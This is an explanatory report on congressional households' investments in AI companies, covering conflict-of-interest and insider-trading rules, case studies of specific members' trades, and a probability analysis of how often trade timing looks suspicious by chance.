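A stricter definition could count only companies that get most of their revenue from AI. It would include Nvidia and the developers and start-ups that sell little besides AI, but exclude Amazon and Microsoft, along with any household whose only AI investments were in companies like them. The dollar total would probably fall by more than half, because Nvidia accounts for only about 16 percent of the money in top technology stocks in the Unusual Whales figures, and most holdings in the specialized companies Sludge counted are small.

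The headcount would probably fall less sharply, because a household drops off the list only if none of its investments qualify. The Pelosi and Gottheimer households would stay, since each owns Nvidia stock. Calculating the new headcount would require knowing the holdings of all 105 members. A minimum value of $1,000 would have a much smaller effect. It would remove Luna, unless her household has another AI investment, and anyone else with only a tiny stake.

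A wider definition could add power companies and makers of general-purpose electronic parts. This would bring in households that own stock in Texas Instruments or nVent but in none of the companies already on Sludge's list. It would also raise the totals for households already counted, such as the Pelosis, who own Bloom shares. Counting every technology company, including Apple, would add more households. But a count limited to individual stocks worth more than $1,000 couldn't go much above Campaign Legal Center's 258.

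Including diversified funds would change the count the most. Counting every household that owns a fund with AI companies in it could bring the total to as many as 492 members, not including the few who own AI stocks but no funds. That count would not help much in testing whether AI investments affect votes, because only about 40 members without such investments would be left for comparison.

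## Conflict of interest and the rules that bind Congress

An official has a conflict of interest when a private interest could sway a decision she has a duty to make on the public's behalf. Suppose a representative's household owns Nvidia stock and the House is about to vote on a bill to limit the company's sales to China. She has a duty to judge the bill on the public's behalf, but she could lose money if it passes. She has a conflict of interest however she votes, because the term describes her position and not her conduct.

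If any of those elements is missing, there is no conflict. For example, an Nvidia shareholder who votes on the name of a post office has nothing to gain. Sludge's count documents the private interests of 105 members' households, and the committee seats roughly indicate which decisions those members might face. To identify a conflict, a researcher also needs a particular decision and some reason to think it would affect what the household owns.

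### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

A conflict is actual when an official faces a decision that would affect her investment. It is potential when such a decision may come up in her job but hasn't yet. It is merely apparent when outsiders have reason to suspect a conflict that doesn't exist. For example, a member might sell all her Nvidia stock in the morning and vote on a chip bill in the afternoon. Until she reports the sale, which could take 45 days, anyone who checks her disclosures will think she voted as a shareholder.

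Official usage is looser. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) takes its general definition from a 1989 bipartisan task force, and it covers private interests that "conflict or appear to conflict with the public interest". The task force described a range of situations, from interests that members share with their constituents, which it considered unavoidable in a representative government, to corruption, where an official uses the office to get richer. Between these extremes, it wanted to find the cases in which an official's finances actually impair their independent judgment. Such impairment is much harder to establish than a conflict of interest in the usual sense, because a disclosure form doesn't show why a member voted a certain way.

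Most members of Congress who invest in AI have only potential conflicts of interest most of the time, because few AI bills come to a vote. Members who decide which bills move are an exception. For example, a committee chair who owns AI stocks has an actual conflict while a bill on AI companies is waiting in the committee, even without a vote, because holding the bill back can also affect the stocks.

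### Bribery and campaign donations

Bribery is giving or offering an official something of value in return for an official act. Federal law treats it as a separate crime from acting on a matter in which one has a financial interest. The two are sections 201 and 208 of the U.S. Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2012). A household that buys Amazon stock through a broker has a reason to want Amazon to do well, even though it has made no bargain with the company, which may not know about the purchase.

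Campaign donations pay for elections and don't add to a household's wealth, and House rules forbid members to convert them to personal use. Much of the AI industry's election money goes to super PACs rather than to candidates. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that, ahead of the 2026 midterms, AI developers, executives and investors have given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors.

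That is more than twice the minimum value of all the household investments in Moore and Shaw's October count. The two amounts measure different things, since the donors have given their money away and the households still own their shares. They also create different pressures, because a donor can support a member's opponent at the next election, but Nvidia can't take back the stock of a member who votes against it.

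A lawmaker can have conflicts of interest from both stock holdings and political funding. Goldstein (2026) reported in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* that members of the House Democrats' AI commission had received outsized financial support that seemed intended to shape the party's policy. Selling all their shares would not affect that support.

### The criminal law covers executive officials

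The main criminal law on financial conflicts of interest, 18 U.S.C. § 208, applies to officers and employees of the executive branch, independent agencies, the Federal Reserve banks and the District of Columbia. It bars them from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice or a recommendation counts as taking part.

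Under the standard that Congress set for the executive branch, the interests of a spouse or minor child count as the official's own. Sludge also counts holdings by household, so its method is close to that standard. The AI stocks that belong to Ro Khanna's wife would count as his interest under the standard, even though he doesn't trade them.

The interest also has to be connected to the work. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics, in *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994), summarizes the law as a ban on working on matters that will affect those interests, and its fuller guidance requires "a close causal link" between the matter and any effect on the asset. A Commerce Department official who owns Nvidia stock would normally have to stay out of deciding whether Nvidia may export a particular chip, but could work on fishing quotas.

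The person who appointed the official can waive the rule by deciding in writing, and in advance, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. The Office of Government Ethics can exempt whole types of interest as too remote or inconsequential. A household's share of Nvidia through a fund that owns hundreds of companies is an obvious candidate for such an exemption.

Section 208 doesn't apply to members of Congress. A representative with the same Nvidia stock as the Commerce official can write the export bill, question witnesses about it, amend it and vote on it. If the law were extended to Congress, it would still be unclear which legislation it covered, because its examples are mostly decisions about identifiable parties, such as contracts, claims and applications. For a member who owns Microsoft stock, a contract with Microsoft would much more clearly be a "particular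 matter" than a general law on AI safety would.

### What the House requires

The House's rule on voting dates from 1789. The *Rules of the House of Representatives* require members to vote on every question unless they have "a direct personal or pecuniary interest" in the outcome. In practice, neither the duty to vote nor the exception is enforceable. The official notes to the rule describe compulsory voting as impracticable and record that under most precedents the House has no power to take away a member's vote.

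In one or two early cases, the Speaker decided that a member with a personal interest should not vote. Speakers have since left that decision to the member, in rulings as recent as 2009. In 1975 and 1979 they said they had no power to make the decision. A representative who owns AI stocks therefore decides whether those stocks are a reason to abstain.

The voting rule applies to votes in the House chamber, and most bills never get that far. A member with AI investments can influence a bill's text in committee or help stop it there.

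The code of conduct in the *Rules of the House of Representatives* also bars members from receiving compensation through "influence improperly exerted" from their position. That would cover a representative paid by a company to press a regulator on its behalf. The wording is hard to apply to a rise in a share price after an ordinary vote, since voting is a proper use of the position and every shareholder gains.

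A stricter rule applies to earmarks, which direct federal money to a particular recipient or place. Representatives who request one must certify that neither they nor their spouses have a financial interest in it. A member whose household partly owned a data center could not truthfully certify this for a grant to that data center. Members do not have to make this certification for a bill that makes electricity cheaper for every data center in the country.

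House members also may not serve as officers or directors of public companies, even unpaid. For example, a representative may own $10 million of Nvidia stock but may not sit on the company's board.

### What the Senate requires

A senator who believes that voting would be a conflict of interest may decline to vote, in committee or on the floor. As in the House, each member decides whether to do so. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest* also describes a ban on compensation from improper influence, in nearly the same words as the House ban.

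The Senate goes further than the House on legislation that serves a member's own finances, but its rule is worded very narrowly. The *Standing Rules of the Senate* bar senators from knowingly using their position to advance a bill if "a principal purpose" is to further only their own financial interest, only that of their immediate family, or only that of a "limited class" to which they belong. The Senate Ethics Committee's summary leaves out the word "only", which makes the rule look stricter than it is. A tax break written for a start-up that a senator's family controls would probably break the rule. A bill that loosened safety rules for all AI developers probably wouldn't, even if the senator owned stock in several of them, because its supporters could say its purpose was faster innovation or competition with China.

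The Senate has stricter rules for its staff than for senators. A committee employee who earns more than $25,000 and works for more than 90 days in a year must sell any substantial holdings that the committee's actions may directly affect, unless the Senate Ethics Committee gives written permission to keep them. Senators on the same committee can keep such holdings, so an aide who drafts a semiconductor bill may have to sell a large Nvidia holding that the bill's sponsor could keep.

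Senators do have to step aside in one situation, when they are negotiating for a private job. They must file a public statement and recuse themselves from matters in which the prospective employer creates a conflict or the appearance of one. A senator negotiating a job offer from Microsoft has to stay out of decisions that a colleague with $5 million of Microsoft stock can take part in.

| Person | Must the person step aside over a stock? | Must the person sell it? |
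|---|---|---|
| Executive official | Yes, from particular matters that would affect it, unless a waiver or exemption applies | Not under section 208 |
| House employee who files financial disclosures | Only from contacts with federal agencies or courts on non-legislative matters, unless the employer grants a waiver | No general rule |
| Senate committee employee | No general rule | Yes, if the holding is substantial and the committee may directly affect it, unless the Senate Ethics Committee permits it |
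| Representative | Only if the member decides that the interest is direct | No |
| Senator | The senator may choose not to vote | No |

Both ethics committees hope members will be more cautious than the rules require. The House committee has advised members to avoid situations in which anyone might infer improper action. Taken literally, that advice would rule out many of the investments Sludge counted, but it isn't binding, so members may keep them.

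### An interest shared with many others

Under House precedents, a "direct" interest is one that affects a member individually and "not as one of a class", so even a large holding in a public company doesn't normally stop a member from voting. For example, a bill on chip exports affects a representative who owns Nvidia stock as one of a vast number of shareholders, each in proportion to what they own.

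When a single question once affected several House members' right to their seats, each abstained on his own seat but voted on the others' identical cases. The House treated only the vote on a member's own seat as personal, even though each member had an obvious reason to want the others to win.

Some version of the class reading makes sense, because a rule that disqualified every member with something to gain would leave nobody to vote on the budget. Members pay income tax, and many own homes or have children, so they have a stake in laws on taxes, mortgages and schools. A farmer who represents a farming district may have won the election partly because voters wanted someone who shared their interests.

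The House Ethics Committee's main argument is that when a member can't vote, a whole constituency goes unrepresented on the issue. A House district has about 760,000 residents, and no other representative can vote in their place. If any household investment in AI disqualified a member from voting on an AI bill, every district whose representative is on Sludge's list would have no vote on it, and any state with a senator on the list would lose at least half its votes in the Senate.

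Mass abstention could also change which party wins a vote. Sludge's list has 19 more Republicans than Democrats, and Republicans had four more House seats than Democrats in spring 2026. The published figures don't give the party split in each chamber, but if five more Republicans than Democrats had to sit out a House vote and everyone else voted with their party, the Democrats would win.

However, a serious weakness of the class reading is that it considers how many people share an interest but ignores how large each person's share is. If Nvidia's price rises by 10 percent, a household with $10 million of the stock gains $1 million, no matter how many other shareholders there are. A retiree with $500 of Nvidia in a pension fund belongs to the same class and gains $50. Their holdings seem unlikely to influence them equally when they think about an export bill.

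Some state legislatures require members to recuse themselves over some conflicts of interest. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Conflict of Interest-Related Recusal Provisions* includes a clause of the Alabama constitution that requires legislators to disclose a "personal or private interest" in a bill and bars them from voting on it. Alaska's legislators must declare a conflict before they vote in committee. The scope of Alabama's ban depends on what counts as a personal interest, and if its legislature reads the phrase as the U.S. House reads its own rule, ordinary shareholders can still vote.

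The concern about lost representation applies only to recusal, since a member who sells the stock can vote on everything. The House Ethics Committee objects to forced sales for a separate reason. Congress deals with the whole economy, while most executive officials work in a narrow area. Almost any company could be the subject of a bill, so members would have to sell almost everything. That objection is less convincing for committee work, which is more specialized, and the Senate already makes committee staff sell holdings for that reason.

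Congress chose disclosure instead, on the theory that voters can judge a member's investments for themselves. That depends on voters finding out in time, but the year-end values in annual disclosures are months old when they appear. It also depends on the member running again, and Nancy Pelosi, whose household has the largest portfolio in Sludge's count, plans to retire at the end of her term.

### Josh Gottheimer and the AI commission

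The definition is easiest to apply to Gottheimer, because his household's investments and his role concern the same industry. The household has $8.5 million to $38 million in AI investments, and would gain or lose between $850,000 and $3.8 million if all of them rose or fell by 10 percent. Few laws would raise or lower the value of developers, chipmakers and data center suppliers together, but broad limits on AI development might.

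Gottheimer has co-chaired the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy since December 2025. Its tasks include helping to develop the party's legislative agenda on AI and briefing House Democrats, according to *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025). The commission can't pass or block a bill, but its advice may influence how other Democrats vote. On the day of the announcement, *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (Shaw and Moore, 2025) pointed out that Gottheimer owned stock in companies that wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

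In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), Gottheimer and his fellow co-chairs Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee opposed a major draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A federal AI law could plausibly affect Gottheimer's stocks, so his opposition comes close to an actual conflict, but it is not evidence of his motive. All three co-chairs took the same position, and their complaint that the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment" sounds like a request for a stronger bill.

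Gottheimer has told Sludge that a third party makes the investment decisions. If so, he didn't choose the stocks, which matters when judging individual trades such as the scores of sales on 9 April 2025. He still has a conflict of interest, because his household gains when the stocks rise and his own disclosures list them. Even with a blind trust, he would know about the stocks he had put in until the manager sold them.

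The Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) criticized his selection and mentioned his stocks and a past job at Microsoft. The job may have left him with sympathies or useful knowledge, but unlike the shares, it doesn't by itself give him money if Microsoft does well.

### Members with relevant committee seats

Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, sits on the Energy Subcommittee of House Energy and Commerce. Common Dreams lists her holdings in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, without giving their value. All of these companies except Nvidia, which sells the chips, run large data centers that need a lot of electricity. If the subcommittee took up a bill to make data centers pay for new power lines, it would be deciding whether companies she has invested in should bear some of the cost.

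Her conflict is potential until such a bill comes up, and it could be small even then. The companies are so large that higher electricity costs might barely change their share prices. Without a dollar value for her holdings, no one can estimate what she could gain or lose.

Representative Gil Cisneros, a California Democrat, is harder to assess because much of the information about him concerns trades. Moore and Shaw report that he made dozens of stock purchases in 2026 worth up to $1.2 million, including shares of Nvidia, Amazon, TSMC and the chip designer AMD. He sits on the House Armed Services Committee and also traded shares in Palantir, Oracle and Snowflake, which Moore and Shaw describe as AI-powered defense contractors.

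A larger military budget for AI could benefit all three contractors. But Cisneros has a conflict of interest over them only if he still owns the shares when the committee decides, and a report that he "traded" them doesn't establish that. The committee also mostly sets policy and authorizes spending, while Pentagon officials choose the contractors. Section 208 covers those officials, so they would normally have to stay out of a contract with a company whose stock they owned.

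April McClain Delaney, who has the family-trust interest of up to $500,000 in Zephyr AI, sits on the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, which deals with AI. Much of the committee's AI work might not affect a drug developer like Zephyr, but a research program for AI in medicine could.

A private start-up has few owners, and a bill that mainly helped Zephyr would benefit a small group that includes her family, so under the class reading she would have a much weaker claim to be one shareholder among many. Her holding is less likely than Nvidia stock to be relevant to an AI bill, but if it were, her interest would be more direct.

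### Large portfolios without a clear role

Kevin Hern's family-related holdings, worth up to $3.8 million, include Amazon, Alphabet and makers of semiconductor equipment. He chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, which covers every subject, so his post is less closely tied to AI than Gottheimer's, though his party controls the House. He would have an actual conflict if his committee took up a policy that would affect those companies, but his post alone doesn't show that it has.

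Rob Bresnahan, a first-term Republican, has up to $4.5 million in AI assets. Moore and Shaw don't connect him to any position with special influence over AI. If an AI bill came to the House floor, he would have the same kind of conflict as any other member with AI stocks. His would be one of 435 votes and would probably not decide the outcome, so he would have little to gain by voting to benefit his portfolio.

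Bresnahan's maximum is higher than Hern's, but Hern probably has more opportunity to influence AI policy, so the size of a portfolio is a poor guide to how much a conflict matters. A $50,000 holding could matter more than either member's if it belonged to a committee chair deciding whether to hold a hearing on the company.

### Energy and Commerce and Judiciary

House Energy and Commerce and House Judiciary each have about ten members invested in AI. The maximum for their investments is $9 million on Energy and Commerce and $5 million on Judiciary. If those figures are committee totals, the average maximum per investor is about $900,000 on Energy and Commerce and $500,000 on Judiciary. The actual averages are probably well below that.

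Together the two committees would account for at most about 4 percent of the October maximum for all of Congress. The largest portfolios must belong to members outside them, since the maximum for Gottheimer's household alone is $38 million. The members with large AI investments are mostly not the ones with a lot of power over AI bills.

The committees' work still matters greatly to the companies. A copyright bill before Judiciary could decide whether developers must pay for the books and articles they use to train AI models, and an antitrust bill could limit how Alphabet or Microsoft expands. A member of either committee who owns stock in one of these companies could face an actual conflict in a markup on any of those subjects, and the House's voting rule would not normally require the member to abstain.

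Ten investors can't control a committee by themselves, but a few votes often decide a markup. The investors' potential influence depends on whether they agree with each other, which party they belong to and whether one of them is the chair, but the published figures don't include that information.

### Should lawmakers share the economy's risks?

The House Ethics Committee also defends stock ownership by arguing that members shouldn't be cut off from the economic interests of the people they represent. A lawmaker whose savings fall in a recession has a personal reason to try to prevent one. Forcing members to keep everything in cash or government bonds would protect them from many of the consequences of bad economic policy.

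Diversified funds address most of this argument. A member who invests in an index fund still loses money when the economy does badly, but has much less reason to favor any one company. Suppose Congress makes data center owners pay for power lines, and electricity becomes cheaper for factories and shops as a result. A member who owns only Amazon stock is exposed mainly to the cost, while a member with a broad fund also owns some of the companies that save money.

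A fund doesn't remove the conflict completely, because a law that hurt all of the largest technology companies would noticeably reduce the value of an index fund. A sector fund would be little better than individual stocks.

Owning stocks of any kind also only partly aligns a member's interests with those of constituents. Many Americans own none, and AI affects them mainly through their jobs, electricity bills and safety. A member who moves from Nvidia stock to an index fund shares the interests of shareholders in general, which can still differ from those of a worker whose employer replaces staff with AI to save money.

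## How insider trading differs, and what the timing of trades shows

Insider trading is the act of buying or selling on important information that isn't public, in breach of a duty, whereas a conflict of interest is a position someone is in. Sludge counted what households own, so its figure of 105 members is relevant to conflicts of interest but provides almost no evidence about insider trading.

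The general ban on insider trading comes from securities law and covers everyone from company executives to their friends. Before the STOCK Act of 2012, lawyers disagreed about whether the ban covered members of Congress, because it wasn't clear whose trust a lawmaker would betray by trading on a government secret. The act states that members are not exempt, and that they owe a duty of trust to Congress, the federal government and the public over information they get through their position.

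To win an insider trading case about official information, a prosecutor must prove that a member of Congress learned the information through the job and knowingly traded on it, or passed it to someone else who did. The information must also have been nonpublic at the time and important enough that a reasonable investor would want it before deciding to trade. A well-timed trade based on luck or a newspaper article doesn't meet this standard.

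### A conflict without a trade, and a trade without a lasting conflict

Suppose a senator inherits $2 million of Nvidia stock and never buys or sells a share. She chairs a committee that is considering a bill to limit chip exports, and she attends secret briefings on the subject. She has a serious conflict of interest for as long as she owns the stock. But even if something she heard in a briefing persuaded her to keep it, she can't have committed insider trading in Nvidia, because she hasn't traded it.

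Suppose a representative owns no stocks. On Monday he learns in a closed meeting that the government will approve a large sale of Nvidia chips to China on Thursday. He buys $40,000 of Nvidia stock that afternoon and sells it on Friday for $44,000. He has probably broken the law, but he had a financial interest in Nvidia for only four days, and Congress may not have considered anything that affected the company during that time.

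A year-end list of assets would show the senator's holdings but not the representative's trades. The representative's two transaction reports would give the dates of those trades, but a reader would also need to know about the meeting.

### Why proof against a lawmaker is hard

A transaction report gives the date of a trade and a value range, but not the time of day, the reason or the name of the person who placed the order. If a broker chose the stock, a prosecutor has to show that inside information reached the broker. If a spouse chose it, the evidence may lie in a private conversation that both spouses deny having.

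Political information is also harder to classify than corporate information. A drug company's executives either know that a trial has failed or they don't. A senator may know that a colleague is leaning toward a bill, which is useful but uncertain, and reporters and lobbyists may have heard the same thing. The defense can argue that the information wasn't important or was already public.

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause is another obstacle. It protects members from being questioned outside Congress about their legislative work, and prosecutors generally can't use legislative acts as evidence against them. A court may therefore refuse to admit what a member heard or asked in a committee meeting, even though that may be the best evidence of what the member knew.

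Prosecutors avoided most of these problems in the best-known conviction of a recent member. Chris Collins, a New York Republican, sat on the board of a small biotechnology company while he was in the House. In 2017 its chief executive emailed him that its main drug had failed a trial, and Collins called his son, who sold shares before the news came out. Collins pleaded guilty in 2019, and President Trump pardoned him in 2020. Prosecutors had an email, a phone call and a trade in quick succession. Because the secret came from the company rather than Congress, they didn't have to use his legislative work.

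None of the four episodes below comes with evidence of that kind. They are worth examining because reporters and campaigners have called their timing suspicious, and in each case some of the public facts weigh against that suspicion.

### Four senators' households and a hearing in May 2025

On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI with executives including OpenAI head Sam Altman, who said regulation could be "disastrous" for the US lead over China. *Four senators bought AI stock while Senate considered deregulating AI*, by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), found that the households of two committee members bought Google shares that same day. CREW wants to ban members of Congress from trading stocks.

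| Senator | On the committee? | Purchases | Date in May 2025 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), with his wife | Yes | Google | 8 | $4,004 to $60,000 |
| Shelley Moore Capito (R-West Virginia), by her spouse | Yes | Google | 8 | $1,001 to $15,000 |
| John Fetterman (D-Pennsylvania), apparently for a child | Yes | Google | About 15 | $1,001 to $15,000 |
| John Boozman (R-Arkansas), with his wife | No | Google, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon | 13 to 30 | $5,005 to $75,000 |

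Moran's total of $4,004 to $60,000 matches four purchases in the lowest value range, $1,001 to $15,000, and Boozman's total matches five. Together, the four households bought between $11,011 and $165,000 of stock, and CREW acknowledges that the purchases "were not huge".

The hearing was public, so anyone could have watched Altman testify and then bought Google stock. Investors also had an obvious reason to buy it that day, because they often buy a large company's stock after a sudden drop. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had lost more than 7 percent of its market value the day before, after an Apple executive testified in court that searches in Apple's web browser had fallen.

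A private tip would more likely have concerned the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Google and other companies reportedly lobbied for the ban, which the Senate later dropped. CREW has no evidence that any of the four senators passed on such information. Moran and Boozman said in 2022 that brokers made their trades, and brokers also seem to manage the accounts of Fetterman's children. CREW does not include a response from Capito.

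The three Commerce Committee members still had a conflict of interest, because their households had put more money into a company whose regulation the committee was discussing.

### Josh Gottheimer's account and the tariff pause

On 9 April 2025 President Trump paused most of the tariffs he had announced a week earlier, and shares in many AI companies jumped. Gottheimer's account had "scores of sales" that day, according to Common Dreams' summary of Moore and Shaw's September report. The summary gives no dollar amounts. Gottheimer had said before the report was published that a third party manages the account.

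The direction of these trades matters more than the date. Someone who knew in advance that good news was coming would buy stocks, or at least hold them until prices rose. If the sales took place in the morning, the seller missed a rally that lifted the S&P 500 by more than 9 percent. If they took place after the announcement in the early afternoon, the seller got better prices by acting on public news. Neither case looks like a profit from advance knowledge of the pause. Purchases earlier that day would be more suspicious, but the published summary mentions only sales.

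House members and their families made 1,865 trades in April 2025, by far the most in any month since January 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal count that Fortune (2025) reported in June. More than a dozen households made over 700 of those trades between the tariff announcement and the pause. Ro Khanna and Rob Bresnahan reported the most transactions, and both said outside advisers had made them.

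When markets swing sharply, managers sell to limit losses, raise cash or return a portfolio to its planned mix. Heavy trading on a volatile day is therefore normal, and most of the people trading that day had no connection to the government.

### Lisa McClain's household and xAI

In December 2025 McClain's spouse bought up to $250,000 of private stock in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Moore and Shaw point out that the purchase came "just days before" the Pentagon announced a major integration with xAI. The household has made up to $515,000 in AI purchases since that month, of which the xAI stock is the largest. The others include private stakes in Apptronik, which makes humanoid robots, and Saronic, which builds uncrewed boats.

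This purchase is harder to explain away than the others because it was larger, wasn't one of thousands of trades, and came before news that could have raised the stock's value. If the household reported it as a single transaction, it was worth at least $100,001. Moore and Shaw's article doesn't include a reply from McClain.

However, xAI's work for the Pentagon was already public. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded xAI and three other AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. An investor who had read about those contracts could reasonably have expected more. The December announcement may also have had little effect on the company's value, since investors then valued xAI at hundreds of billions of dollars.

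Buying shares in a private company is also a poor way to profit from a tip about next week's news. A buyer has to find a seller or join a funding round, agree on terms and sign documents, so they may have decided to buy weeks before the reported date. Selling quickly afterward can be just as difficult. xAI was raising money that winter and announced a $20 billion funding round in early January, though it isn't clear whether McClain's spouse bought in that round.

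The published disclosures don't show when the household decided to buy or whether McClain knew about the Pentagon's plans at the time. An investigator would need to know both to use the date as evidence of insider trading.

### The Khanna family trust and Nvidia

Two much smaller trades attracted more attention. A trust that benefits Khanna's wife, Ritu Ahuja, sold between $1,001 and $15,000 of Nvidia stock in early September 2026 and an amount in the same range on 7 October. *California Dem's wife caught in curious Nvidia trade* (Koehn, 2026), a New York Post report, dates the first sale to 4 September, while *Rep. Ro Khanna Faces Questions Over Stock Trading as Nvidia Investigation Looms* (Maxwell, 2026) dates it to 3 September.

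Nvidia fell into a crisis in November, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. *How Trump may have profited from Huang's return to Nvidia* (Landers, 2026) reported that he was back within weeks, after Trump intervened to reinstate him. The share price fell 48 percent from its October high to 20 November, a period that also included the company's quarterly results. According to Kadoa's figures, the price rose 33 percent on 23 November, the day Huang returned, to about 31 percent below the high.

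Those prices limit what the trust could have gained by selling. If both sales were for the top of their reported range and made at the October high, the trust sold $30,000 of stock that would have been worth $15,600 at the low point. It therefore avoided a loss of at most $14,400, which had shrunk to about $9,300 by the end of 23 November. The actual loss avoided could be less than a tenth of that.

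By comparison, Khanna's household owned at least $3.4 million of AI stocks. The news site NOTUS found that his family bought Nvidia stock ten times in 2025, including a purchase of $15,000 to $50,000 in May. Greenblatt writes that disclosures suggest the family still owned Nvidia stock when Huang later testified before Congress. Someone who knew the price was about to halve would have had a strong reason to sell the rest.

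The suspicion has some basis because Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, which takes an interest in Nvidia's chip sales there. His office told the California Post that neither he nor his staff had received any briefing on the matter, and that he had "provided zero direction or input into any trades". Khanna said on NBC in late November that he hadn't known about the matter or the sales.

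The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet that is highly critical of Khanna, reports in *Ro-lling in Dough* that his father-in-law controls the family trusts. Khanna has told reporters that his father-in-law set them up and that professionals manage them. If others run the trusts, a prosecutor would have to show that Khanna had inside information and that he passed it to someone who could order a sale.

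Chris Josephs, a co-founder of the investing platform Autopilot, said that "the perception of it is just not good" even if no insider trading took place. His comment fairly describes an apparent conflict of interest, and it would apply to almost any sale the trust made before bad news.

### How many trades Khanna reports

The trust's two sales were among thousands that Khanna has disclosed. Published counts differ widely, partly because they cover different periods and kinds of investment.

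Georgetown University students counted 4,787 stock trades for Khanna between January 2025 and October 2026, more than for any other member of Congress. Skinner (2026) reported in *Khanna, Armstrong, McCaul* that this was nearly 55 percent of all trades by House Democrats. The next two representatives were Michael McCaul of Texas, with 1,447 trades, and Gil Cisneros of California, with 1,446. By Maxwell's figures, Khanna also accounted for almost a third of the 14,989 trades in the whole House.

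The Washington Examiner's *Ro Khanna reports over 5,400 stock trades in 2025* gives a higher number for a shorter period because it uses Khanna's annual disclosure. The Washington Free Beacon's *Ro Khanna Dethrones Stock Queen Nancy Pelosi* cites a New York Times count of roughly 7,200.

| Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,787 | January 2025 to October 2026 | Stock trades, counted by Georgetown students |
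| 5,402 | 2025 | Trades by family trusts in the annual disclosure |
| About 7,200 | Since 2025 | Trades in stocks and other securities |
| 27,683 | Up to 5 November 2026 | All trades in an online tracker |

The annual disclosure includes options and funds as well as stocks, which may explain why its total for one year exceeds the students' total for 22 months. None of these reports reconciles the totals. By any of these totals, the trusts trade so often that a reporter can find a trade close to almost any event.

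### How often chance produces a striking date

In 2025 the Khanna trusts traded on 244 of 252 trading days, by the Washington Examiner's count. A full week without a trade would have required at least five of the eight days without trades to be consecutive. If those eight days were scattered at random, the chance that any given week had no trades would be about seven in a billion. A trade by the trusts in the week before a big announcement is therefore no evidence of insider trading.

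Trades in one particular company are a better test. Suppose an account trades Nvidia on ten days of the year, chosen at random, and Nvidia has one major surprise that year. The chance that none of the ten trading days falls in the five trading days before the news is:

242/252 × 241/251 × 240/250 × 239/249 × 238/248 ≈ 0.815

That leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one trade falls in the week before the news by luck alone. A large company usually makes several important announcements a year, including four quarterly earnings reports. With six announcements, spaced so that the weeks before them don't overlap, the chance that at least one trade falls in one of those weeks rises to 73 percent.

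| Days in the year when the account trades the stock | Chance of a trade in the week before one announcement | Chance of a trade in the week before at least one of six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12% |
| 10 | 18% | 73% |
| 50 | 67% | Over 99% |

An account that trades many companies is much more likely to trade shortly before a surprise by coincidence. If it trades each of 20 AI stocks on ten random days in a year, and each company has one surprise that year, there is about a 98 percent chance that at least one trade will fall in the week before that company's surprise.

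The Khanna trust's October sale came about a month before the news, so a fair calculation needs a longer window. An account that sells a stock on ten random days a year has about a 61 percent chance of selling at least once in the 22 trading days before a given event. The trust may have sold Nvidia more or less often than that, but a sale within a month isn't a remarkable coincidence for an active account.

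Real trades aren't spread evenly, because managers often trade many stocks on the same day and react to the same news. The calculation also counts purchases and sales alike, although only a sale helps before bad news. If half the trades were in the wrong direction, the chance of a suspicious-looking match would be lower, but still high for a busy account over several announcements.

McClain's spouse made only a few purchases, including the one in xAI. On the table's figures, a single purchase has a 2 percent chance of falling in the week before a particular announcement. That makes the date of the xAI purchase more surprising than anything in the Khanna trades, but reporters looked through the filings of all of Congress and wrote about the dates that stood out.

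Campaign Legal Center counted 258 members of Congress whose households own individual stocks. If each household bought one stock a year, and each company made one major announcement that year, about five of the purchases would by chance fall in the week before the announcement. The press could report all five and would ignore the other 253.

Investigators can look for trades that are unlikely to be chance, such as one far larger than the account's usual trades or the sale of an entire holding just before bad news. They can also look for sudden changes of habit, such as a household that has never bought options buying them the day after a secret briefing. Messages or phone records would be stronger evidence. Outside researchers usually have none of this evidence, so they test across thousands of trades whether the stocks lawmakers buy do better than similar stocks.

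### Studies of lawmakers' returns

Most such studies build an imaginary portfolio that copies lawmakers' reported trades and compare its return with a benchmark, such as the whole stock market. The difference is called the abnormal return. If many members trade on valuable secrets, their trades should tend to be followed by the stocks they bought beating the benchmark and the stocks they sold lagging it.

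The earliest well-known results suggested that senators had a large advantage. *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate* (Ziobrowski and colleagues, 2004) examined senators' trades from 1993 to 1998. A portfolio that copied their purchases beat the market by 0.85 percentage points a month, or more than 10 points a year. One that copied their sales lagged it by 0.12 points a month.

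In 2011, the same team applied its method to more than 16,000 trades made by about 300 House members between 1985 and 2001. The members' purchases beat the market by 0.55 percentage points a month, a smaller advantage but still a larger one than most professional fund managers achieve.

*Capitol Losses* (Eggers and Hainmueller, 2013) found nearly the opposite. It examined the portfolios that members held between 2004 and 2008, including stocks they kept for years. The average investor in Congress underperformed the market by 2 to 3 percent a year.

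All three studies cover periods before the STOCK Act. Belmont and colleagues tested trades made after it in *Do Senators and House Members Beat the Stock Market?* (2022) and found no sign that members were good at picking stocks. In an earlier version of their work, the stocks senators bought did worse than those of similarly sized companies in the same industry, by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points over the following one to six months.

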